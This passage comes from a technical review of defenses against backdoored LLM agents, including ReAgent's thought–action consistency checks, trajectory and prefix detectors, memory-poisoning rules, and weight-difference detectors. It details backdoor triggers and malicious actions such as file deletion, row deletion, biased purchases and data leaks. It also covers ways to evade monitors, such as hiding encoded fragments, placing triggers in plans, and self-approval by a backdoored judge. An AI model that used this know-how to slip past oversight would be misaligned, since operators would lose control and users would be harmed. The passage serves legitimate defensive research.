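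1. The agent writes that it needs to check the file's content. Its action displays the file and then deletes every .txt file in the parent directory. The execution check flags the deletion because the thought does not mention it.
2. The agent writes that it will count the occurrences with a search command, and does so. The execution check passes this step.
3. The agent gives the answer, three. This step also passes.
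4. The planning check guesses that the user wanted to count the word "error" in a log file. This matches the request, so the check raises no alarm.

The planning check misses the attack because the agent's thoughts never mention the deletion. An attacker could instead train the agent to write that it needs to delete the text files. The thought would match the action and pass the execution check, but the guessed instruction would probably include a deletion the user never asked for. Li, Liang and colleagues call this a dilemma for the attacker, since avoiding one check makes the other more likely to catch the attack.

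Detection may still come too late, because the planning check runs after the task is complete, when the files are already gone. The execution check could hold each action until the model approves it, but in the printed example the run continues after the alarm. The paper's attack success rate is the share of attacks that escape detection, so a deletion that ReAgent detects afterward counts as a success for the defense. An operator could run the planning check on the thoughts so far before any purchase or deletion, but nobody has reported testing this.

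### Results on three tasks

The agents and attacks were set up as in the rewriting experiment. The agents handled files, databases and shopping, and ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. The malicious step appeared either in the action alone or in both the thought and the action. Li, Liang and colleagues poisoned half of the task training data and added 2,000 ordinary conversations. The ranges below cover the three models.

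| Agent and trigger | Malicious action | Attack success, action only | Attack success, thought and action | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files, ".txt" | Deletes text files | 24–47% | 24–30% | 3–6% |
| Database, "update" | Deletes rows from the updated table | 2–33% | 4–10% | 5–10% |
| Shopping, "sneaker" | Buys Adidas sneakers | 10–48% | 12–37% | 12–24% |

ReAgent worked best on the database task. At least 97% of those attacks succeeded when the agent only rephrased the request, so the backdoors fired reliably and the drop in attack success is probably due to ReAgent. The file results are harder to interpret because some of those backdoors may not have fired.

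Averaged over the nine combinations of task and model, ReAgent missed 27% of attacks when the malicious step appeared only in the agent's action, compared with 19% when it also appeared in the thought. An attacker would therefore have done better, on average, to keep the malicious step out of the thought.

Another defense, SelfCheckGPT, generates several responses and checks whether they agree. It missed 52–94% of the attacks, with false-positive rates of 7–32%. It probably missed so many because a reliable backdoor produces the same bad action each time, so the responses agree.

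Many of ReAgent's false alarms came from small differences in wording. The model might guess "within my price range" where the user had written "below $40.00", and treat this as a discrepancy. It also sometimes treated "need to purchase" and "looking for" as different. Shopping requests specify sizes, colors and prices, so the model has more details to guess wrong, which may explain the higher false-positive rate. ReAgent's explanations help a user dismiss such alarms, but this requires a person to read them.

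Reviewing the flagged runs could take a lot of reading. Suppose one run in 100 contains an attack, and the reported rates apply to whole runs. At the rates for the action-only attack on GPT-3.5's database agent (2% missed, 10% false positives), an operator would get about ten false alarms for each attack detected. At the rates for Llama 3's shopping agent (48% missed, 22% false positives), the operator would get about 42.

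Li, Liang and colleagues describe the heavy poisoning as a demanding test. Heavy poisoning should make a backdoor activate reliably, but it does not make the malicious behavior subtle, and they did not train any of the agents to evade the checks. The agents were also weak by current standards, completing 10–32% of the file tasks and 17–40% of the database tasks.

A further test on the file task used GPT-4o, which completed 45.1% of the tasks. With ReAgent, attack success was 12%, compared with 24–44% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the false-positive rate was 6%, compared with 5%. With SelfCheckGPT, attack success fell from 64–78% to 23%. A stronger model therefore seems to help both defenses, and the gap between them narrowed.

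### What each part contributes

Li, Liang and colleagues also ran the planning check and the execution check separately. The planning check did better against attacks written into the agent's thoughts and cut attack success to as little as 4% on the database task. The execution check generally did better when only the action was malicious. Using both checks improved detection overall.

With GPT-3.5, though, the planning check caught action-only attacks about as well as the execution check did. This is surprising, because the thoughts in these attacks should contain no sign of the malicious step. The paper suggests that GPT-3.5 is good at working out the malicious instruction from a single step. The paper's prompts suggest a simpler explanation, that the planning check may have seen the actions too. The prompt for the database agent tells the model to examine "thoughts and SQL command traces",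 although the formula includes only the thoughts.

The paper's database example shows the same mismatch. The user asks for a salary update, and the agent updates the salaries and then deletes the employees. Its thoughts mention only the update, yet the guessed instruction includes the deletion. The model may have received the commands as well, or the word "update" in the thoughts may have activated the backdoor while the model was writing its guess. A log of the exact text sent to the model would settle this. The judge's verdict is also contradictory, since it labels the two instructions consistent and then lists the deletion as suspicious.

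Asking for explanations reduced false alarms more than missed attacks. In one comparison, explanations lowered the false-positive rate from 38% to 6% and attack success from 14% to 10%. Automatic text-similarity measures were a poor substitute for the language model. The guessed and real instructions often differ by only a few words, such as "Adidas", so harmless and attacked runs both get high similarity scores.

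On the file task, ReAgent flagged 5% of runs by a clean GPT-3.5 agent and 6% of runs by a clean Llama 3 agent. Its low false-positive rates on that task therefore did not depend on the agent having a backdoor.

### Triggers outside the request

ReAgent's tests use attacks based on the work of two teams, Wang, Xue and colleagues (BadAgent) and Yang and colleagues. The tests omit the observation triggers that both teams also tested.

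The execution check should still work fairly well when the trigger is outside the request. If a particular file in a directory activates the backdoor, and the agent again displays one file and deletes others, the thought and the action conflict just as they did when the trigger was in the request. The same holds for a date in the system prompt or a series of cues spread over several steps, provided that the final malicious action departs from the thought before it.

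The planning check is more doubtful, because good agents change their plans when they learn something. An agent asked to repair a program might find a damaged temporary file and decide to delete it. The guessed instruction could then include a deletion that the user did not request but would welcome. A backdoor activated by an observation could lead to a very similar thought. The planning check, as Li, Liang and colleagues define it, receives the thoughts and the instruction but not the observations, so it could not determine which deletion was justified.

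Memory causes a similar problem. If an agent has saved from an earlier session that a customer wears size 9, the size may appear in its thoughts even though it isn't in today's request, and the planning check could flag it as an added intention. None of the reported tests involved saved preferences, so the false-positive rate could be higher for an agent with long-term memory.

Researchers could test some of this with the existing agents from *Malice in Agentland*. These agents upload private data when a trigger appears in a web page or a customer record, even though the user never asks for the upload. Running ReAgent on them would show whether it detects observation triggers when the harm is one its checks should catch.

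### A backdoored model judging its own work

ReAgent assumes that an agent with a backdoor can still analyze its own behavior. Li, Liang and colleagues defend this by saying that users would only deploy an agent with strong analytical abilities. But users would normally assess those abilities without the trigger, and the agent may have to judge its own behavior while the trigger is in its input.

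The planning check includes the user's real instruction, so when the trigger is in the request, the judge reads the trigger word for word. The execution check may also expose the judge to the trigger, because the agent's thoughts often repeat words from the request, such as a file name or "update".

The good database results show that this exposure does not always ruin the judgment. The backdoor had learned to respond in the middle of a task, and the judging prompts differ considerably from the task prompts. If the backdoor fires during judging, it could help detection by adding the malicious step to the guessed instruction. An attacker who expected self-checking could train the model to approve its own actions whenever the trigger is present. The paper did not test such an attacker.

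A separate model from another developer would be a safer judge, and ReAgent allows this because its consistency functions can use any language model. Observation triggers might also be less of a problem for the judge, because the checks as defined leave out tool outputs. Such a trigger would reach the judge only if the agent repeated it in its thoughts or actions.

### Harmful choices that satisfy the request

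Li, Liang and colleagues emphasize that this comparison is limited when the user leaves a choice open. If a customer asks for sneakers and the agent always buys Adidas, the purchase satisfies the request, and a clean agent might have bought the same pair after considering other brands. The attacker avoids the dilemma here because the agent can openly write "I will buy these Adidas sneakers" without contradicting the user.

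Yet ReAgent caught at least half of the shopping attacks in every test. The paper's shopping example suggests how. A customer asks for men's Stan Smith sneakers, and the agent searches for Adidas Stan Smiths. The planning check infers a request for Adidas and flags the brand because the customer didn't mention it. But Stan Smith is an Adidas model, so a clean agent could have made the same search, and the added word is only weak evidence of bias.

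The reported false-positive rates do not show how often this would happen to an agent without a backdoor. According to the ReAgent paper, the clean test requests contained no trigger words, so the clean shopping requests did not mention sneakers. Measuring that rate would require having a backdoor-free agent buy sneakers for customers who name no brand. If the check flags a brand whenever the agent chooses one, it will catch the attack but also flag many legitimate purchases.

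Thought-Attack is a harder case. Yang and colleagues trained an agent to send every translation to one chosen tool, though the training data offered three suitable ones. They counted both the runs that used only the attacker's tool and the runs that called it at least once, since one call is enough to eavesdrop on the text.

This attack would pass the execution check if the agent writes that it will use the tool and then uses it. The planning check might flag the tool's name as an addition, but a clean agent must also pick one of the three tools and would name it in its thoughts. Yang and colleagues argue that Thought-Attack is harder to defend against because it leaves the agent's outputs unchanged. ReAgent has access to the thoughts and actions, which do change, but it has no basis for flagging the choice as wrong.

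An operator could supply that basis by listing approved translation services. For shopping, the operator would need a rule for judging whether one pair of sneakers is better than another.

A different test starts from the reasons the agent gives. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method that edits the prompt to change the factors a model's reasoning presents as decisive, then checks whether the model's behavior changes as that reasoning implies. Suppose the shopping agent writes that it chose an Adidas pair because it was the cheapest. A tester could replay the search results with a cheaper pair from another brand. If the agent still buys Adidas, price was probably not the deciding factor. The tester would not need to know the trigger or suspect the brand. Using this method to detect backdoors is still only a proposal, and clean models would sometimes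 fail the test because their explanations are not always accurate.

### Does written reasoning show what drives an action?

Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what led the model to its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning is often unfaithful. Models frequently use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning, and they can keep writing steps long after settling on an answer. Their reasoning tends to be more faithful when they need it to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness also depends on the combination of model, task and type of reasoning, so a result for one agent may not hold for another.

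A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the explanation works much like a backdoor trigger. The execution check can still catch the attack when the thought doesn't reveal the trigger, as long as the thought disagrees with the malicious action. In the file search, the check succeeded because the thought left out part of what the agent was about to do.

The check would be less useful if clean agents often contradicted themselves. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured this with models playing poker. When the agents wrote their decision on a labeled line, their move contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A simple program that searched the free text for the decision reported contradictions in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. Most of these were the program's reading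 errors, because the agents' reasoning mentioned moves they later rejected.

An execution check should therefore produce fewer false alarms if the agent has to state its next action in a fixed format. A backdoored agent might include the malicious action in that statement, but the planning check could then at least examine it.

Wang found a larger gap between the reasoning and the decision. In a separate test, Haiku estimated its chances, restated a betting rule and then chose a move. In 218 of 1,928 decisions (about 11%), the estimates were roughly right but the stated decision broke the rule. All but one of these errors were too cautious, and telling the model to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved them. So a model with no planted backdoor can have a consistent preference that its reasoning does not support, and a stricter check that tested the reasoning might wrongly flag this as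 an attack.

Phone apps allow a wider range of actions than poker, and *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found frequent mismatches between reasoning and action in agents that operate them. The study compared the correct action at each step with the one the agent took and the one its reasoning implied. Agents often identified the correct action in their reasoning but then did something else, for example by getting the action's details wrong. Correct actions after mistaken reasoning were less common. Larger models had fewer mismatches overall, but still had a sizable number in which they reasoned correctly and then acted incorrectly.

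Each of these mismatches could set off a false alarm. The two categories leave out steps where the reasoning and the action were both wrong in different ways, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher. But an 8-billion-parameter model inferred what the reasoning implied, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes.

Disagreement between an agent's stated reasoning and its actions is therefore some evidence of a problem, though how much depends on the agent. Agreement is little evidence of safety, since *Unreal Thinking* (2026) describes a backdoor that changes a model's reasoning and output together, so the two can support each other. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns that audits based on reasoning traces are unsound if the traces do not reflect the model's computation. The problem may grow with newer models, since OpenAI's *Safety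 overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

### Triggers in the agent's own plan

An input filter cannot detect a trigger that first appears in the agent's plan. Suppose the shopping agent favors Adidas after writing that it will compare prices. The request, the search results and the saved notes can all be free of the trigger. A monitor could read the plan but might not flag it, because a customer would want the agent to compare prices. The plan may also vary between runs, so repeating the same request might not reproduce the attack.

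The best evidence comes from DarkMind, Guo and colleagues' attack on customized chatbots. Some of its triggers take effect as soon as they appear in the reasoning. Others add further steps after the chatbot has finished its normal reasoning. In a test of the first kind with GPT-4o, the trigger was an addition operation in the solution to a math problem. The backdoor activated for about half of the triggers in the first two reasoning steps and for 93.8% of those in the third. The experiments did not involve agents, but agents usually take many steps, which may give such a trigger more opportunities to take effect.

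Guo and colleagues looked for a defense by comparing the distribution of tokens in 100 normal and attacked replies. The distributions clearly differed because the attack made the chatbot write out extra reasoning. When they changed the attack to suppress this text, the difference almost disappeared, while attack success fell only from 67.2% to 64.5%. They did not test comparing thoughts with actions.

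ReAgent's checks might catch some of these attacks. If the backdoor turns an addition into a subtraction, the final answer will follow from the altered reasoning, so the execution check should pass it. The planning check might catch the change. If the real problem is about buying two more apples, the problem guessed from the altered reasoning could be about giving two away, and the judge could notice the difference.

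A coding example in the same paper would be harder to detect. When words such as "bank" or "secure" appeared in the reasoning, the chatbot replaced a secure random-number function with a predictable one. The rest of the code stayed the same and still worked. The planning check would find little to flag. The execution check could flag the code if the thought specified a secure function, but only if the judge could recognize the chosen function as insecure.

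Blocking the trigger between the thought and the action is difficult because an agent usually writes both in one response. An operator could ask a second model to predict the action from the thought and compare the prediction with the agent's action. Dong and colleagues used a similar method to measure mismatches between thoughts and actions in phone agents. A second model from another developer would probably not share the backdoor, but Dong and colleagues' results suggest that its predictions would also differ from many actions that the backdoor did not cause.

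Some triggers may affect only later steps, and the operator has more room to intervene there. Feng and colleagues write the agent's next context as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t, m_t, o_t\}$$

where $p_t$ is the plan, $m_t$ the retrieved memory and $o_t$ the tool's output. Removing or rewording $p_t$ before the next step could break the link between the trigger and the later action. The agent might then lose track of its plan, and a reworded plan might still activate the backdoor if it responds to meaning.

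The planning attacks that Feng and colleagues ran with BackdoorAgent do not fill this gap. Their main tables use an attack called BadChain for the planning stage, and Guo and colleagues describe BadChain as placing its trigger phrase in the user's question. BackdoorAgent can also alter a plan directly and record the steps that follow, so researchers could use it to insert a trigger into the plan and test whether comparing the agent's thoughts with its actions detects the attack.

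## Detectors that read the whole run

Trajectory detectors need a description of an attack. Some learn it from recorded runs that include attacks, and others apply a rule that a researcher wrote, such as "the agent read its memory and then sent an email". ReAgent needs no such description because it looks for conflicts between an agent's thoughts and actions. Feng and colleagues called for defenses that reason over whole trajectories after finding that token probabilities gave only a weak signal.

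### Scoring a run as it grows

A prefix detector scores the run again after every step, using everything recorded so far. If $x_i$ is the thought, action and observation at step $i$, the score after $N$ steps and the step at which the alarm sounds are

$$s_N = f(x_1,\dots,x_N), \qquad N^* = \min\{N : s_N > \tau\}$$

Lowering the threshold $\tau$ brings earlier alarms but also more false ones. An alarm after the last step may help people explain an attack, but it comes too late to prevent it. A test of such a detector therefore has to report how much time an alarm leaves to stop the attack, as well as how many attacks the detector catches.

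### Four fragments in four tool outputs

Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. In their system, a manager agent divides each request among three specialized agents, which query a database or call weather, news and geography services. In attacked runs, some tools attached an encrypted fragment of a malicious program to their normal results. After the agents finished, a separate program controlled by the attacker collected the fragments and ran the malicious program if it could reassemble all four.

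The agents' models had no backdoor and did not need to react to the fragments, so the study tests whether a detector can find an attack spread across several observations. It does not test whether a detector can recognize a trigger that changes a model's behavior.

The 2,082 runs came from five open models and averaged 14 steps. The detector combined many small decision trees and used 22 statistics about the observations' text. Its threshold allowed false alarms on about 1% of runs without fragments.

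| Kind of run | Number of runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No fragments | 1,101 | 1.1% |
| Fragments, but the malicious program did not run | 553 | about 80% |
| Fragments, and the malicious program ran | 428 | 99.5% |

The 80% follows from the paper's figure of 27.6% for the first two rows together. Fernandez Arias and colleagues count both rows as safe because they label a run by its outcome. An operator might count the second row as unsafe, since someone had tampered with the tools in those runs too. By that count, the detector flagged about 89% of all runs with fragments, and the relevant false-positive rate is 1.1%. But the outcome matters if every alarm stops the agent, because most alarms on safe runs would interrupt a task that would have finished without harm.

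In successful attacks, the median alarm came twelve steps before the end of the run. Fewer than 1% of detected attacks set off an alarm before the first fragment arrived, so the detector reacts to attacks rather than predicting them.

This result depends on training the detector on prefixes. A version trained only on complete runs caught 99.1% of successful attacks, but it left a median of five steps and raised false alarms on 30.7% of the runs whose fragments never became a working program. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut those false alarms to 7.1%, but it then caught 86.0% of successful attacks, with three steps left.

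Even the latest of these alarms came early enough for the operator to stop the run, because the attacker's program started only after the agents had finished. An attack that assembled itself during the run would leave less time.

### What the earlier steps added

Encrypted text is easy to spot because it lengthens the tool output and has high entropy, meaning its characters are hard to predict. Fernandez Arias and colleagues therefore built a second detector that reads only the current observation, much like the screens for single tool outputs. They also rewrote the recorded fragments as ordinary English words that still encoded the same program, and retrained the detectors on the altered records.

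The table shows how many successful attacks each detector caught when the threshold aimed for false alarms on 1% of runs without fragments.

| Fragments | Observation length available? | Run so far | Current observation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Yes | 99.3% | 100% |
| Encrypted | No | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| Ordinary words | Yes | 65.2% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary words | No | 44.4% | 30.4% |

Reading the whole run made little difference when the fragments were encrypted. A detector could usually catch the attack from a single strange observation, although nobody could reconstruct the malicious program from it. The earlier steps gave a clear advantage only in the last row, where the researchers had removed the random-looking text and withheld the length. Even there the benefit depended on the tools, as the detector that read the run so far did better with all five models on the database tasks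 but worse with four of the five on the other tasks.

Length was a strong cue throughout. A simpler detector with ten features got about 60% of its predictive weight from the average length of the observations. The word-encoded fragments were about a third longer than clean tool output. Fernandez Arias and colleagues hid length from the detectors but did not shorten the fragments, so other statistics may still have reflected length.

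Losing both cues also delayed the alarm. For the detector trained on complete runs, removing the length features moved the median alarm on word-encoded attacks from step 7 to step 12. Only 22.3% of attacks set off an alarm before the fourth fragment arrived. The detector still flagged 98.6% of them by the end of the run, but this figure is not comparable with the table because it was measured at a fixed threshold of 0.5, without the 1% limit on false alarms.

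### New tools and new models

The detector's threshold did not transfer well between sets of tools. Fernandez Arias and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The detector scored 0.891 on new tasks with familiar tools. It scored 0.647 when trained on the database runs and tested on the other environment, and zero when the two were swapped.

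Although the F1 score was zero, attacked runs still tended to get higher scores than safe ones, with an AUROC of 86.4%. The threshold was in the wrong place because normal database output looks different from the weather and news data. An operator could recalibrate it with labeled runs from the new environment, but would first need some attacked runs. A 4-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned to read the raw text, raised the F1 score from zero to 0.531 in the difficult direction and made almost no difference in the other.

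Detectors can fail similarly when the model changes. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, trained detectors on 1,198 runs from six commercial and open models, half of them attacked. The detectors used 51 features, including the time between steps, the order of tool calls and the size of the data going in and out. They were right 92.7% of the time on the model they were trained on and 49.2% on other models, which is no better than guessing. The timing features varied most between models. A detector trained on all six models, and given the identity of the model behind each run, was right 90.6% of the time.

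Sanna's test covers some request triggers, because one of its two attacks activates on words such as "confidential" in the user's query. The other uses tampered tools that activate on certain file paths or database queries. However, Sanna checked that every attacked run differed measurably from normal runs in at least two features, so the test excluded any attack that the detector could not have detected. It also excluded backdoors in the model's weights.

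### Monitors trained for other problems

A monitor that recognized misbehavior in general would not need examples of each attack. Fernandez Arias and colleagues tried three such monitors on the encrypted fragments, and none worked. A 7-billion-parameter model, asked whether each run was safe, caught 1.2% of successful attacks. A 3-billion-parameter model caught 56.3%, but only 18.6% of its alarms were correct, which is worse than flagging runs at random. Both models are small by current standards, so a stronger one might do better. AgentDoG, a guard model trained on examples of unsafe agent behavior, flagged 93.2% of successful attacks, but it also flagged 91.8% of all runs.

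These monitors look for bad behavior, but the agents in this attack did the user's task normally while the fragments accumulated in their memory. Detectors trained only on clean runs to flag anything unusual also failed. They averaged each statistic over the whole run, which probably diluted a cue that appeared in only one or two steps.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a monitor for ordinary agent errors, and did not test it on backdoors or any other attack. They took about 31,700 correct runs and had a language model write a faulty version of each. The faults were of three kinds:

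- The agent fails the task because of bad reasoning or a wrong action.
- It succeeds but takes unnecessary steps, such as going around in a loop.
- It carries on when the task is impossible or already finished.

TrajAD is a 4-billion-parameter model that reads the run at regular intervals and identifies the first faulty step, so that the agent can go back to just before that step and try again. On held-out runs, its F1 score, averaged over normal and faulty runs, was 81.81%, compared with 70.43% for the best untrained model. It both identified the faulty step and described the fault acceptably in 53.75% of cases, compared with at most 9.07% for untrained models. On a kind of task it had not trained on, TrajAD detected faults almost as well as a version trained on that task (83.09% against 83.84%), but it was worse at finding the faulty step.

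TrajAD might flag a backdoor that adds an unrequested action, such as deleting a file, because the action resembles a redundant step. It would be less likely to flag a backdoored shopping agent that buys Adidas sneakers without redundant steps. Returning the agent to an earlier step to try again may not help either, because the trigger would still be in the request, the date or the search results.

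### Fragments that look ordinary

Two of the researchers behind the early-detection study also examined fragments that a detector cannot tell from normal text. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, proved a limit on any monitor that reads one fragment at a time:

$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} \le \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{benign}}, P_{\text{attack}})$$

TPR is the share of attacked fragments that the monitor flags, and FPR is the share of harmless fragments that it flags. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Flagging a fragment is one such event, so TPR and FPR cannot differ by more than TV. If TV is 0.05 and the monitor flags 5% of harmless fragments, it can flag at most 10% of attacked ones, however sophisticated it is.

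A monitor that reads all the fragments avoids this limit, but it still has to recognize what they form together. Hu and Wang hid a malicious program in three ordinary-looking fragments and ran the attack 50 times on a 14-billion-parameter model. They set every monitor to a 5% false-positive rate.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Reads all the fragments without decoding them | 0 |
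| Tries standard decoding methods | 0 |
| Asks a language model to reconstruct the program | 6 |
| Runs a trained prompt-injection detector on the whole run | 10 |
| Knows the encoding method and decodes the fragments | 50 |

Hu and Wang present the last monitor as an upper limit rather than a usable defense, since a real operator would rarely know the encoding. Fernandez Arias and colleagues' detectors did better on fragments made of words, perhaps because the detectors had been trained on examples of the same attack and the fragments still lengthened the observations.

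A detector can also score well on a benchmark by using an irrelevant cue. On R-Judge, a benchmark of safe and risky agent runs, Hu and Wang got an AUROC of 94.0% using only features of each run's length. Performance fell to chance when attacked and safe runs had matching lengths.

### A memory recall before an email

Some attacks force the agent to take certain steps in a certain order, and a monitor can look for that order without reading any text. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studies an attack that plants an instruction in the agent's memory. In a later session, the instruction tells the agent to email private information to an outside address. If the address is only in memory, the agent has to look it up there before sending the email.

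The resulting rule flags any session in which the agent calls its memory-recall tool and then its email tool. Leong applied it to 2,520 sessions with nine open models. The rule flagged 1,879 of the 1,919 sessions in which the attack succeeded (97.9%) and 40 of the 601 in which it failed (6.7%), for an AUROC of 95.6%. A classifier trained on 19 features reached 99.0%, but a lookup table did equally well, because the sessions contained only 22 distinct combinations of feature values.

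All 2,520 sessions contained the poisoned instruction, so the 6.7% is a false-positive rate among failed attacks and does not describe normal use. In a separate experiment on harmless sessions with 13 models, the rule flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of sessions. An assistant that looks up a colleague's address and then writes to her produces the same sequence of calls as the attack. If one session in 100 were an attack, fewer than 4% of alarms would be real even at the 24.7% rate.

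Checking the recipient did not solve the problem. In one test, a filter for outside addresses flagged all 129 legitimate business emails, and combining it with the recall rule still flagged 45%. An earlier version of the paper recommended the rule as a first filter before a check on recipients, but Leong has withdrawn that recommendation and now describes the sequence as a precondition for the attack rather than evidence of malice.

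The rule also depends on how the agent reaches its memory. For a log of tool calls to guarantee a visible recall, every path $\pi$ from the stored instruction to the harmful action must include a retrieval $r$ that the log records:

$$\forall \pi\;\, \exists r \in \pi : \mathrm{observable}(r) = 1$$

Leong tested four models with memory available only through logged calls, and the log recorded the agent reading the poisoned entry in all 289 successful attacks. But in many agents, the surrounding software inserts memory entries without a call. Leong compared the two designs on GPT-4.1 with an attack modeled on MINJA. The log recorded the agent reading the poisoned entry in all 80 successful attacks with visible calls, and in none of the 141 where the software inserted the entry.

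That contrast follows from the design of the test, because in the second arrangement the searchable memory held nothing for the agent to recall. The test shows that the attack can work without a visible recall, but not how often real attackers would avoid one. Developers can close this gap by logging the software's own retrievals, and standard monitoring formats already include a record type for them. The log would then show that a retrieval took place, but not which entry caused the email or whether the email was legitimate.

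Leong tested agents with clean models, but a backdoored model can produce a similar sequence. Zhang and Pei's agents, backdoored through fine-tuning, read the user's stored information through a memory tool and then leak it in calls that look like ordinary document searches. A rule triggered only by emails would miss this. Extending the rule to searches would probably flag a lot of normal work, since agents often read stored user information before searching.

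### What a backdoor in the weights leaves behind

Fernandez Arias and colleagues note that a backdoor planted by fine-tuning may leave none of the statistical traces that their detector uses. The detector finds the foreign text that their attacker must put into tool outputs before any harm can occur. A fine-tuned backdoor needs no inserted text, because its trigger can be a date or a brand name that would have been in the record anyway. The first unusual entry may therefore be the harmful action itself.

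Reading the whole run can give little warning, as the date-triggered agents built by Pallakonda and colleagues show. In 95–97% of triggered cases where the malicious upload occurred, the agent issued it together with the tool call the user wanted. A monitor could not predict the upload from the preceding steps and had to stop the upload call before it ran.

The rest of the conversation still helped in judging the call, by reducing false alarms. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor first runs a small classifier on each call in isolation, and this classifier alone flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. A language model then reads the conversation and reviews the calls that the classifier scores as most dangerous, which cut the false alarms to the 1.73% given earlier. Reading the conversation added no detections, because the classifier had already caught every upload.

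The shopping agent leaves a weaker trace. At the rates in Yang and colleagues' test of the observation trigger, a rule that flagged every Adidas purchase would catch 78% of attacked runs with a false-positive rate of 9%. But the defender would have to know the brand to write the rule, which would also flag real customers who want Adidas. A learned detector also needs examples of the attack, which a defender cannot reliably produce without knowing the trigger.

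No one has tested the detectors built by Fernandez Arias, Sanna, Leong, Liu and their colleagues on a model with a backdoor in its weights. Hu and Wang's limit suggests when the detectors would fail on such a model. They state the limit for single fragments, but the same argument applies to a monitor that reads the whole run. If triggered runs have nearly the same distribution as clean ones, no detector can distinguish them using only the record.

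## Inspecting and retraining the model

Most of the defenses discussed so far examine what the agent reads and writes. When the backdoor is in the model's weights, a defender can also inspect the weights for the planted rule, or train the model until the rule stops working. A defender can do either without knowing where the trigger will appear, but needs access to the weights, which API customers do not have.

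Inspecting or retraining the model does not help when the model is clean and the poison is in memory, as in AgentPoison and MINJA. It could help when the backdoor is in the model and a memory entry supplies only the trigger.

### Reconstructing the rule from examples

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot plant a rule through poisoned labels and also make it too hard for a defender to learn. Suppose the attacker trains a model on a set $S$ of examples, each labeled by whether it contains the trigger. Let $B(M, x)$ be 1 if the backdoor in model $M$ fires on input $x$, and 0 otherwise. Then

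$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S), x)$$

is itself a classifier for the trigger. A defender who knows the training procedure and has as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and get an equally good classifier. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

The proof does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly. It also assumes that the defender has examples that set off the backdoor, which Kaneko suggests could come from adversarial testing or investigating an incident. One bad purchase gives a shop's operator one example, whereas Yang and colleagues used about 40 poisoned examples to make their request backdoor fire every time.

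### Watch the Weights

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a detector that requires the suspect model and the base model it was fine-tuned from, but no examples of the trigger.

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights: $\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}}$. Do this for two matrices in each layer, the output matrices of its attention and feed-forward parts.
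2. Split each difference into separate directions with a singular value decomposition, $\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. Each $u_i$ is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output, and $\sigma_i$ is the size of that change. Keep the 20 directions with the largest changes.
3. Run ordinary inputs through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the model's activations (its hidden states) for each token. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way.
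4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside the recorded range for any direction. Then widen the range to include it.

The method assumes that the backdoor is among the largest changes fine-tuning made, so that a trigger pushes the activations unusually far along one of these directions. A backdoor that was already in the base model would largely cancel out in the subtraction. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method on the fine-tuned weights alone, and detection ranged from perfect to nearly random, depending on the model.

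Their main tests used chat models with backdoors that switched off refusals when a trigger appeared in the prompt. In eight of nine setups, the detector flagged 93–100% of triggered conversations, with false-positive rates below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged 66.67%. Zhong and Raghunathan believe this was because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the conversations they used to set the normal ranges. The detector did much better when they repeated the test with other words. An agent's trigger could easily be a common word too. If the data used to set a shopping agent's normal ranges included requests for sneakers, the effect of the word "sneakers" would fall within those ranges.

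### Why it flagged nearly every agent task

Boisvert and colleagues tested this detector on their backdoored agents, whose triggers were in tool outputs and web pages. It flagged every attacked task on both benchmarks, but it also flagged 97% of benign τ-Bench tasks and 100% of benign WebArena tasks. Because it flagged nearly everything, its perfect detection rate is not evidence that it recognized the backdoor.

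Boisvert and colleagues blame the calibration data. For τ-Bench, they set the normal ranges with 1,000 samples from a mixture of mostly general tool-calling examples and few airline tasks, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. For WebArena, they used 10,000 traces that another project had collected on the same websites. Matching the websites was not enough, perhaps because the other project's agent had a different prompt or wrote its steps differently.

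The τ-Bench sample may also have been too small. Zhong and Raghunathan show that after $n-1$ normal samples, the false-positive rate is at most about $2t/n$, where $t$ is the number of directions. With their settings, a 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the limit is above 100% after 1,000 samples, which guarantees nothing, and about 26% after 10,000. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would take about 256,000 samples, although the actual rate can be far below the limit.

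The formula applies only when new tasks resemble the calibration samples. If Boisvert and colleagues used similar settings, the 100% rate on WebArena probably reflects a mismatch between its tasks and the calibration samples, since 10,000 well-matched samples should have given a better result.

Training a model to be an agent could make the problem worse, because learning to operate websites changes a model a great deal and the largest directions may represent ordinary web skills instead of the backdoor. If the trigger does not appear in the agent's own logs, an operator could calibrate on them, which would match the agent's real work much better.

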